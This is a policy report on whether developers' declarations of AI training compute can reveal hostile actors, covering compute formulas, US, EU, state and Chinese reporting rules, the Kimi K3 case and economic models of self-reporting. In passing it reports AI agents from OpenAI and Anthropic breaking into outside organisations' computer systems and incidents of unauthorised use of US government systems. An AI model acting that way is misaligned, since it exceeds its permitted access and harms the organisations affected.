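# Can developers' own reports of AI training runs protect a country against hostile actors?

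## What a training report is, and who counts as hostile

A training report is an account, filed with a government, of the computation that produced an AI model: how large it was, what hardware it ran on and when. Several governments have asked AI developers for these reports since 2023. They reason that the amount of computation behind a model roughly indicates what the model can do, and that a developer can estimate this amount before the model exists. Large developers already track their computing closely because it costs so much, so honest ones can report it with little extra work. But the people a government has most reason to fear would rather it knew nothing about their work, so they have the least reason to file.

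### Training compute and its two formulas

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. To train a language model, chips process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), repeatedly predicting the next token, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. The whole computation is called a training run, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the classic case for monitoring training compute, which is that a large run needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of power, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace.

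One way to estimate training compute starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains the factor of six. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because some models use just a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the rest add no operations. It leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra operations that very long texts require, but is still fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

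The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could do in a second. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, it is close to 10^15 in the usual 16-bit number format. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%. Training Llama 3.1 on H100s reached 38% to 43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

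Suppose a developer trains a model using 10^26 operations, on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11, chip-seconds. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would use roughly 10^26 operations.

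Utilisation is the weak point in the hardware formula. At 20% the same run needs 64,000 chips, and at 60% it needs 21,000, so an official who knows only the chips and the dates can estimate the size of the run only to within a factor of three. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting language models from one type to another, used the standard assumption of 40% utilisation to estimate about 77,500 chip-hours for a model called LLaDA, but the developers had reported 130,000. The two figures match only if utilisation was 23.9%, which the paper treats as a diagnostic, not a measurement. Erben and colleagues report that the two formulas usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. The European Commission's stricter guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*.

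*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, has the kind of detail a government might receive. It gives a total of about 250,000 chip-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000, and 5.7 × 10^22 operations. (The 10^26 run above is some 1,750 times larger.) Main pre-training took 235,000 of the chip-hours, and final adjustments took 4,000. A phase for long texts is reported as taking about 20 hours on "up to" 512 chips and using roughly 2,000 chip-hours, but 512 chips running for 20 hours would use more than 10,000. Perhaps all 512 chips ran only briefly, or perhaps one of the numbers is a mistake. Nothing suggests concealment. Even a detailed, voluntary report can contain figures that need explaining, so a government needs staff who will check the arithmetic.

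### Declarations, third-party reports and inspections

A declaration is a report that an actor files about its own activity, whether or not the law requires it. A third-party report comes from someone else, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips, the firm that sold them, or a whistleblowing employee. In an inspection, officials or people they trust examine the chips, logs or building themselves.

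A working regime would probably use all of these. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

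Self-reporting covers only what developers themselves declare, which people often overlook when they argue about it. If a cloud company tells the government that an unknown customer has rented 30,000 chips for three months, that is valuable, but the customer has reported nothing. The government learned of the rental through a reporting duty on the cloud company, which it could impose without asking developers for anything.

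Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not control. A government can check whether the declaration is correct or whether it is complete. Suppose a company owns two data centres and declares a single training run of 10^26 operations at the first. If the run took 3 × 10^26 operations, the declaration is incorrect, and inspectors who visit the site can find the error in good logs. If the figure is accurate but the company also trained a second model at the other site, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and the first site's logs may not reveal the second run.

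*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the completeness problem further, into undeclared use of clusters the government knows about and use of clusters it does not know about. Officials can ask the operator of a known cluster about unaccounted-for hours, but they do not know whom to ask about a hidden one. Technology that makes declared sites more trustworthy does not reveal training elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips that produce verifiable records of their own use, concedes that such records cannot rule out training in ordinary data centres or in secret ones.

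The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and IAEA (2013) links correctness to declared activities and completeness to the absence of undeclared ones. Completeness is much harder to establish. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared activity. This is not an accusation against those 61 states, but it gives some idea of how long it takes to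 establish completeness, even with inspectors on the ground.

### Four kinds of actor

In this report, a hostile actor is one that benefits from a government's ignorance of its activity and will withhold or falsify declarations to preserve that ignorance. The definition is based on conduct and motive rather than location, so it can include domestic developers of large models and exclude foreign ones.

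The easiest case is the cooperative domestic laboratory. It files on time, its two estimates roughly agree, and it answers follow-up questions. A government can learn a good deal about the state of AI from its reports, but nothing directly about anyone else.

A domestic developer may shade its reports to keep its total below the threshold at which duties begin. Often it can do so without lying, because experts disagree about what belongs in the total. Erben and colleagues would leave out experiments that the developer abandoned along the way. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count them, and they warn that loose rules invite "creative compliance". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues say this figure left out the cost of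 the more powerful model from which DeepSeek-V3 had learned. A developer becomes hostile when it files a figure it knows to be false or leaves out a run it knows it should report. If it only picks the most flattering reading of a vague rule, it is a nuisance rather than a hostile actor, and the remedy is a clearer rule.

A foreign company under a rival government is harder to classify, but its nationality alone does not make it hostile. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies then releasing reasoning models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had also published a misleadingly low cost figure. Its nationality predicts neither fact. Nationality does affect who can compel a company to answer and whether its own government might order it to keep quiet. If such a company breaks a rule,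 outsiders may struggle to tell whether its government was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help, because a host government that detects and reports the violation has shown some good faith, while one that stays silent may be complicit.

The last kind of hostile actor is a state or criminal group running a covert programme. It will either file no report or file a false one as cover. A wealthy state could obtain 32,000 advanced chips and the power and cooling to run them for three months, but a criminal gang almost certainly could not, and would have to use much smaller models or models that other people had trained. A reporting rule aimed at very large runs is therefore unlikely to affect the gang. It is less clear whether such a rule could help a government learn anything about the state.

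### The claim, in a strong and a weak form

The sceptics' strong claim is that a government learns nothing about hostile actors from self-reporting, and their weak claim is that it learns too little to rely on self-reporting alone. People switch between the two, usually by defending the weak claim and then concluding that the reports are not worth collecting, which only the strong claim would support.

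Some published views do not fit neatly on either side of this line. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, is sceptical on broader grounds. He thinks governments can regulate uses of AI at home, but that structural constraints weaken the traditional tools for regulating development at the global frontier. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, is more favourable to reporting. It argues that reporting duties could carry over from arms control to AI, but as a low-intensity form of oversight, of the kind states accept for lower-risk weapons. That view is compatible with the weak claim.

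Because the strong claim is absolute, one solid counterexample defeats it. A false declaration might contradict something the government already knew and lead investigators to the hidden activity. Honest declarations could also help, because if most owners of large clusters account for their chips, investigators can concentrate on the chips that nobody has accounted for. Even a refusal to file can be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that a party which will not cooperate has something to hide. The strong claim would gain support if hidden programmes had come to light only through defectors, spies or luck, and the declarations on file had played no part, even for comparison.

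The weak claim is about rates, so single cases are weak evidence for or against it. The best evidence for it would be a measured gap between people's reports about themselves and what independent observers later found, especially if the gap was widest among those with the most to hide. Strong evidence against it would be a regime that regularly exposed concealment without inspectors or third-party reports. Reporting of AI training is too new to have produced either kind of evidence, so most of the evidence has to come from older regimes for weapons, taxes, whaling and pollution.

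How well that evidence carries over depends on how easy a training run is to hide. Daley calls a large run "a reasonably visible industrial event", but Anthropic, the AI company, thinks training runs are far easier to conceal than the subjects of past arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Both can be right, because a building that holds 32,000 chips is hard to hide, but, as Baker and colleagues observe, finding a data centre is far from enough to know what its chips are doing.

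## Checking whether the rule reaches the actor

A hostile actor needs to lie only if a rule requires it to report. If no rule applies, it can lawfully stay silent, and the government learns nothing from its silence. A rule may not apply because the actor is in another country, its training run is too small, or it never takes the step that triggers a report, such as releasing a model. Every rule governments have adopted or proposed so far has at least one of these gaps.

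### The American proposal of 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, telling the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule in September 2024. As Clark, McGuinness and Zane explain in *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements*, the rule covered only "US persons", which broadly means American citizens, residents and companies. They would have had to report if they were conducting or planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if they had a very large computing cluster, whatever they used it for.

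Companies would have reported every quarter on the previous three months and any plans for the next six. A company would first notify the bureau that the rule applied to it, and the bureau would then send it questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The bureau wanted to know who held the finished model, how the company protected it from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. Cluster owners would have had to give the location and total computing power of each cluster.

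The rule came closer than any other to giving a government notice of a model before it exists. A developer planning to start training in March would have had to disclose the plan in its report for the quarter ending the previous September.

The cluster threshold was less useful than it looks. It stood at a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size gets through 10^26 operations in about a month. The 32,000 chips that could do the same work in three months have only a third of the required speed. If an American cloud company had rented those 32,000 chips to a foreign developer, probably nobody would have had to report, because the cluster was too small and the developer was not a US person. (The Commerce Department had proposed a separate know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, which might have filled this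 gap.)

The penalty was also small. The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, under which anyone who wilfully refuses to answer such questions risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost nearly €140 million at the €2 per chip-hour implied by the EngGPT2 developers' estimate. Only the threat of prison could have deterred a company with that much to spend, and only if an American court could reach its executives.

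President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not finalized its proposal by then, and there is no sign that it has since.

### Europe's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and reaches further, applying to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers book their chips well in advance, so an honest developer should know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold.

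Companies above the line must also test their models for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act exempts developers from some requirements if they publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), which anyone can then download and run. But this exemption ends at 10^25 operations, as the Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) explains. Huxiu equates this threshold with a model of about 70 billion parameters, but the size depends on how much data the model is trained on. A model with 70 billion active parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and a smaller one can cross it by training on more.

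The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The 36 people in the title make up the evaluation unit and would presumably also have to help check the calculations in any declarations.

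The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. Third-party reports through these channels might expose a developer that should have notified the Commission and did not.

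In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

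There is no public sign that any Chinese developer has notified the Commission or received a request, but a company can notify without announcing it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and a Chinese entry on it would be the clearest evidence. Huxiu reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, and that no Chinese developer of large models did. That code does not cover training compute, so their absence from it is weak evidence about notifications.

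### State laws in America

Since the federal proposal lapsed, American states have written their own rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model, but the main report is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially changed model. The report includes the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and the developer's assessment of the risks, but need not include how much computation the training took.

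Developers must also report serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

Large developers, which SB 53 defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have further duties. Every three months by default, they must send California's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep a current filing with the state on their ownership and business details. Officials can use these filings to identify whom to question, but the filings don't list training runs. Because the states define "large" by revenue, a developer that sells almost nothing doesn't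 have to file, however much it trains.

### Federal measures in 2026

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the federal government before public release, so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. There is no penalty for staying out. American companies may still feel some pressure to join, because the government used export controls that same month to force Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for a time, as Huxiu recounts. But a foreign developer with something to hide would not volunteer.

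In October the administration announced a rule requiring AI companies to report security incidents to the government immediately, according to Yicai's *特朗普政府要求AI公司在发生安全事件后立即上报* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's summary of a state television report. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure of several incidents involving unauthorised use of US government systems. Like the 2024 proposal, the rule is federal and compulsory, but it covers security incidents rather than training, so a company that trains an enormous model without such an incident has nothing to report.

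The nearest thing to a successor is a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This is broader than "US persons", because a Chinese company that sells access to American customers operates in American foreign commerce. It is also broader than an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that draft would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would have excluded a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing.

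The duties in the bill depend on the developer's size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to register with a new official at the Commerce Department, undergo yearly audits, and report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million each per day.

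The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for defying the order. But the Secretary could use this power only against a model that the government knew about.

### Triggers at training and triggers at release

The rules differ most in what makes a report due.

| Rule | Who reports | What makes a report due | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
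|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal (2024, never final) | US persons | A planned or current run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | Companies placing models on the EU market | Training above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Release; incidents; for large developers, internal risk assessments | At release; 15 days or 24 hours; every three months | $1 million per violation |
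| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Release; incidents; for large developers, registration | At release; 72 hours; filing kept current | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal framework (June 2026) | Volunteers | A coming release | Before release | None |
| Federal incident rule (October 2026) | AI companies | A security incident | Immediately | None reported |
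| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations in US commerce | Release; incidents; for large developers, registration and internal risks | At release for the main report | $1 million per violation per day |

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations between January and March. It uses the model internally to write software and design a successor, then releases the original model in October. Under the 2024 proposal, officials would have heard of the run before it started. Under SB 53, the main report arrives in October, after six months of internal use during which someone could have stolen the model. A large company's summary of the risks from internal use may reach California's emergency office sooner, but only if the company has assessed those risks.

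The 2024 proposal would have revealed the model even if the company never released it, because training triggered the duty to report. If only release triggers the duty, a developer can keep its most capable system secret without breaking the rule or lying. Readers can miss this in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because both use training to decide who counts as a developer. Anyone who begins a training run of more than 10^26 operations counts as a developer from that day, but a developer that is not large and has no incident owes no report until release.

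The EU duty falls between the two. Its formal trigger is training, because the two-week notification period starts when a model crosses 10^25 operations. But the Act regulates products, and it exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe must notify during training, while one that trains a model only for its own use, or for customers elsewhere, probably does not have to.

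A government also learns least from release triggers about the models it can most easily examine itself. Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials can download and test it. EU agencies have begun doing this with Chinese models on secure infrastructure, according to Ofonagoro's *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Testing needs no cooperation from the developer and shows what the model can do, but not how much computation went into it.

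China's rules also depend on release. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. No amount of training compute triggers this duty, and the measures exempt organisations that do not offer their AI to the public. The regulator can ask for more information when it wants to. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator was investigating the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. But Chinese officials have no duty to share what they learn with Brussels or Washington.

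None of these rules reaches a covert state programme. A military laboratory that trains a model on its own chips, sells nothing and publishes nothing is not a US person, places nothing on the EU market and takes no part in American commerce. Its government could order it to report at home, but is unlikely to do so for a rival's benefit. Only an international agreement, like the one Daley imagines between the United States and China, would oblige such a laboratory to declare its training runs. For now, the laboratory breaks no reporting rule by staying silent, and investigators have no false statement to disprove.

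### Kimi K3 and the two thresholds

Foreign companies that sell their models abroad are a more promising target, but whether the rule covers them depends heavily on its threshold. One example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which about 104.2 billion are active for any one token, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of chips it used for the main training, how many hours they ran or how many tokens they processed. An outside estimate from November 2026 is that Moonshot used 2,000 to 3,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for two to three months.

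The calculation below uses that estimate, and its result is not a figure from Moonshot. A Blackwell chip's peak speed in the 16-bit format is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it does about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

- Low case: 2,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 9 × 10^14 = 0.9 × 10^25 operations
- High case: 3,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9 × 10^14 = 2.1 × 10^25 operations

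Utilisation could be from 20% to 60%, which widens the range to between 0.5 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25. Most of that range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but all of it is far below the American threshold of 10^26. If Moonshot trained in an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed, the top of the range rises to 6.3 × 10^25, which is still below the American threshold.

The formula based on the model gives a rough check. Six times 104.2 billion active parameters is about 6.25 × 10^11 operations per token, so K3 would cross the EU threshold after 16 trillion tokens and the American one after 160 trillion. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog. With the same amount of data, K3 would have used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just short of the EU threshold. It would have needed about ten times as much data to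 reach the American one.

The hardware is in dispute. The Next Web, relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Sources said these were H200s, an older type, which Alibaba denies. Three sources told The Information that the training used Nvidia chips including Blackwells. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 20,000 of them running for two to three months at 40% utilisation would do between 4 and 6 × 10^25 operations. That would put K3 well over the EU threshold. It would also make the American result less certain, because three months of 8-bit training at that utilisation would reach 1.2 × 10^26. But if pre-training used all that computing, K3 must have been trained on at least 66 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as K2. It seems more likely that Moonshot also used the cluster for other work, or used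 it for less time.

Moonshot, if truthful, would probably have to report K3 in Europe but not in the United States. It is not a US person and the run was too small, and either fact would have exempted it from the 2024 proposal. The FRONTIER Act would cover a foreign company that does business with Americans, but the run was probably too small for that law too. One of the world's strongest open-weight models would therefore fall outside every American reporting rule that starts at 10^26.

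Anyone can already download K3 and count its parameters, so Europe would learn only the compute, hardware and training time from a declaration. Moonshot has not disclosed these facts, and they would help officials judge what the company could build next.

### Distillation and later training

A compute threshold is useful only while compute remains a fair guide to what a model can do. Several things weaken that link, and all of them help an actor that wants to stay under the threshold.

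Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities using less compute. Suppose a developer collects ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a stronger model. Training a model of K3's size on those 20 billion tokens takes about 1.25 × 10^22 operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the EU threshold. The stronger model may have taken 10^26 operations or more to train, but those appear only in its own developer's total, as with the model behind DeepSeek-V3. The developer doing the distillation can therefore report its own compute accurately and still lead officials to greatly underestimate its model's abilities.

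The gain from distillation is limited because the developer still needs a capable base model to train, and the distilled model tends to be strongest on the kinds of task its teacher's answers covered. The second limit may not matter to a hostile actor who wants only one dangerous skill.

Better training methods have a similar effect. According to Wallstreetcn, Moonshot's changes made K3's training nearly 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If that holds for larger models, a developer that once needed 10^26 operations to reach a given level of ability now needs about 4 × 10^25, and falls below the American threshold without hiding anything.

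Legislators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow officials only to raise it. Officials would have to consider advances in efficiency when setting the threshold, though such advances are mostly a reason to lower it. Raising it spares small companies as computing gets cheaper. That is a sensible aim for a law about domestic industry, but raising the threshold is the wrong change for finding a hostile actor. The EU has more flexibility because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But the Commission must first know that the model exists, so this power works best on models that are already public.

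Later training causes a different problem, because several companies may contribute to one model. Cursor, which makes coding software, built a model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The base accounted for only about a quarter of the finished model's compute, according to a March 2026 post by Lee Robinson, quoted by Digital Applied. K2.5 is itself a further-trained version of K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train by the usual formula. If K2.5 took at least that much, Cursor's finished model took at least 1.2 × 10^25. That probably puts Cursor's model above the EU threshold, although K2 was well below it.

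For a model built on another model's weights, the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That total is right for judging the finished model, but a company that starts from someone else's weights may not know how much compute the original run used, as Moonshot's silence about K3 shows. If a rule counted only the company's own training, an actor could download K3, add a little training for a harmful purpose and stay thousands of times below any threshold. The criminal gang that could never afford 32,000 chips could do this, and no rule based on the size of a training run would require it to report.

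## Checking whether the actor gains by reporting truthfully

An actor covered by a rule can still file a true report, a false one or none at all. Its choice depends on what it would lose by reporting truthfully, how likely officials are to discover an omission, and what they could do about it. Economists have studied this choice for polluters, and game theorists have studied similar choices for salesmen, train passengers and states with weapons programmes.

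### Why regulators let offenders report themselves

Much of the theory comes from pollution law. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a firm that could break both the limit on its emissions and the duty to report them. Malik (1993) and, independently, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked why a regulator would want such reports. Kaplow and Shavell answered that self-reporting lets the regulator inspect less without weakening deterrence.

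Suppose a regulator oversees 100 factories, of which 40 dump waste illegally. It inspects a random quarter of them and fines any dumper it catches $1 million, so a dumper expects to lose $250,000. The regulator then offers to let any factory that confesses pay $250,000 and avoid inspection. A dumper expects to lose no more by accepting, and a slightly lower charge would give it a reason to accept. If all 40 confess, the regulator has to inspect only a quarter of the other 60, which means 15 inspections instead of 25, and dumping still costs as much as it did before.

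In Kaplow and Shavell's notation, an offender reports if r ≤ ps, where r is the charge for confessing, p the chance of an inspection and s the penalty for hiding. If the penalty is $1 million and the regulator inspects only 5% of factories, it must cut the charge to $50,000 to get confessions, and more factories will find dumping worthwhile. If it never inspects, nobody will pay anything to confess. A heavier penalty can make up for rare inspections, but it can't take more than the offender owns.

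In a fuller version of the model, everyone must file a report, even people who caused no harm, and the regulator inspects most often those who report no harm. Applied to AI, this would mean inspecting most often the companies that report either no large runs or totals just under the threshold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a similar problem, in which an auditor decides how often to check each possible report.

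These models assume that the auditor can reach everyone who should answer. A secret data centre isn't on any list, so random inspections will never reach it, however many inspectors there are. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have made their systems forget certain data, likewise assumes that the auditor already knows the AI model's relevant characteristics, perhaps from an EU registry. An undeclared run would have no registry entry.

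Kaplow and Shavell also explain that a confession saves the most work when the police already know that someone committed a crime, because it ends their search. Similarly, a government that knows 30,000 chips are missing can stop looking once a company admits to having them and proves it. But a government that merely suspects someone may be training a dangerous model learns little from an honest laboratory's report, since another company may still be training one. And if officials must keep watching for secret sites anyway, reports save them little of that work.

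### A condition for truthful reporting

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator sets the penalty for people who confess and can lower it until they do. With training reports, much of the developer's loss comes from revealing the information itself, and the government controls only part of the loss. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it could alter a firm's future earnings. A training report contains plenty of such information. Anyone who learns that a company used 32,000 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations can calculate that it reached 40% utilisation, which it may have wanted to keep from competitors.

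A version of the condition adapted to training reports is that an actor reports truthfully when

D ≤ p(kF + L)

Here D is what the actor loses by disclosing, p is the chance that officials discover an omission, F is the fine and k is the share of it they can collect. L is everything else the actor loses if officials discover the omission, such as customers, contracts and whatever remains of the secret. The right-hand side is therefore the expected loss from staying silent.

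The table uses invented numbers for three actors. The fine is $90 million, the most the EU's AI Act would allow for a company with $3 billion in turnover.

| Actor | D | p | k | L | Expected cost of silence | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic laboratory | $5 million | 30% | 100% | $60 million | $45 million | Yes |
| Foreign company with no local assets | $20 million | 10% | 0% | $50 million | $5 million | No |
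| Covert state programme | $10 billion | 20% | 0% | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | No |

The laboratory would report even if the chance of discovery were only one in thirty, so a few inspectors are enough for a government to keep such a laboratory honest.

A larger fine would not change the foreign company's decision, because the government cannot collect it. Even if the government could collect all $90 million, silence would cost the company an expected $14 million, less than the $20 million cost of reporting. The government could instead raise the chance of discovery to 40%, or threaten something the company values more. If discovery would shut the company out of a market worth $300 million, silence would cost an expected $30 million and the company would report. This threat would work better against a company that sells access to its models abroad than against one that gives its weights away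 and so has much less to lose.

The state programme would not report even if discovery were certain, because it would lose less by being discovered than by disclosing. If it stays silent, it gets months or years of secrecy before anyone finds it, which it would give up by declaring. Better detection could still expose the programme, but it would not produce a truthful declaration. To get one, other governments would have to threaten losses of more than $10 billion or reduce what the programme loses by disclosing, perhaps by disclosing their own programmes in return.

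The same formula works for false reports if p is the chance that officials detect the lie. A false report may be safer for the actor than silence if it satisfies officials, or riskier if it gives them figures to check.

The actor decides using its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people may fail to report because confessing doesn't reduce the penalty enough, because they underestimate the risk or don't realise they have done something reportable, or because they know that detection is unlikely. A well-publicised discovery can correct an underestimate, but an actor with good reason to think itself safe will stay silent.

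The formula also assumes that every consequence can be measured in money and that actors care only about the average outcome. An executive who fears prison may report even when the formula predicts otherwise. A leader who expects a hidden model to decide a war may accept almost any risk of discovery.

### When silence gives the silent party away

Silence can be evidence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them. A sensible buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

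Suppose four companies have trained models with 1, 2, 3 and 4 × 10^25 operations, and each wants officials to think its model is small. If all four stay silent, officials assume each model used the average, 2.5 × 10^25. The company with the smallest model does better by telling the truth, so it declares. The average of the other three is 3 × 10^25, so the company with 2 × 10^25 declares too. The average of the last two is 3.5 × 10^25, so the company with 3 × 10^25 also declares. Officials can then work out the size of the largest model even if its owner stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen without fines for staying silent.

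But Milgrom's buyer can check the facts about the product and also, as Milgrom admits, the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." A government that could verify that developers' reports were both correct and complete would already know about every undeclared run.

Milgrom suggested studying a buyer who does not know how many facts the salesman has. Dye developed a related idea in 1985, in which investors are unsure whether a company's managers have any news to withhold. Silence might then mean bad news or no news. Suppose officials cannot tell the four companies from 96 others that have never trained a large model and cannot prove that they haven't. If all 100 stay silent, officials assume an average of 0.1 × 10^25 operations per company. Even the company with the smallest of the four models would look worse by declaring it, so all four do better by staying silent.

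Officials can reduce the number of companies that could plausibly have nothing to report, even without knowing the size of any run. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that a firm discloses more when investors are more likely to know whether it has received news. Similarly, a company with a known cluster of 32,000 chips can hardly pass for one that has never been able to train a large model. The government could also require every owner of a large cluster to file a report, even if it has no runs to declare. An owner who wanted to hide a run would then have to lie. None of this helps with a cluster that officials do not know exists.

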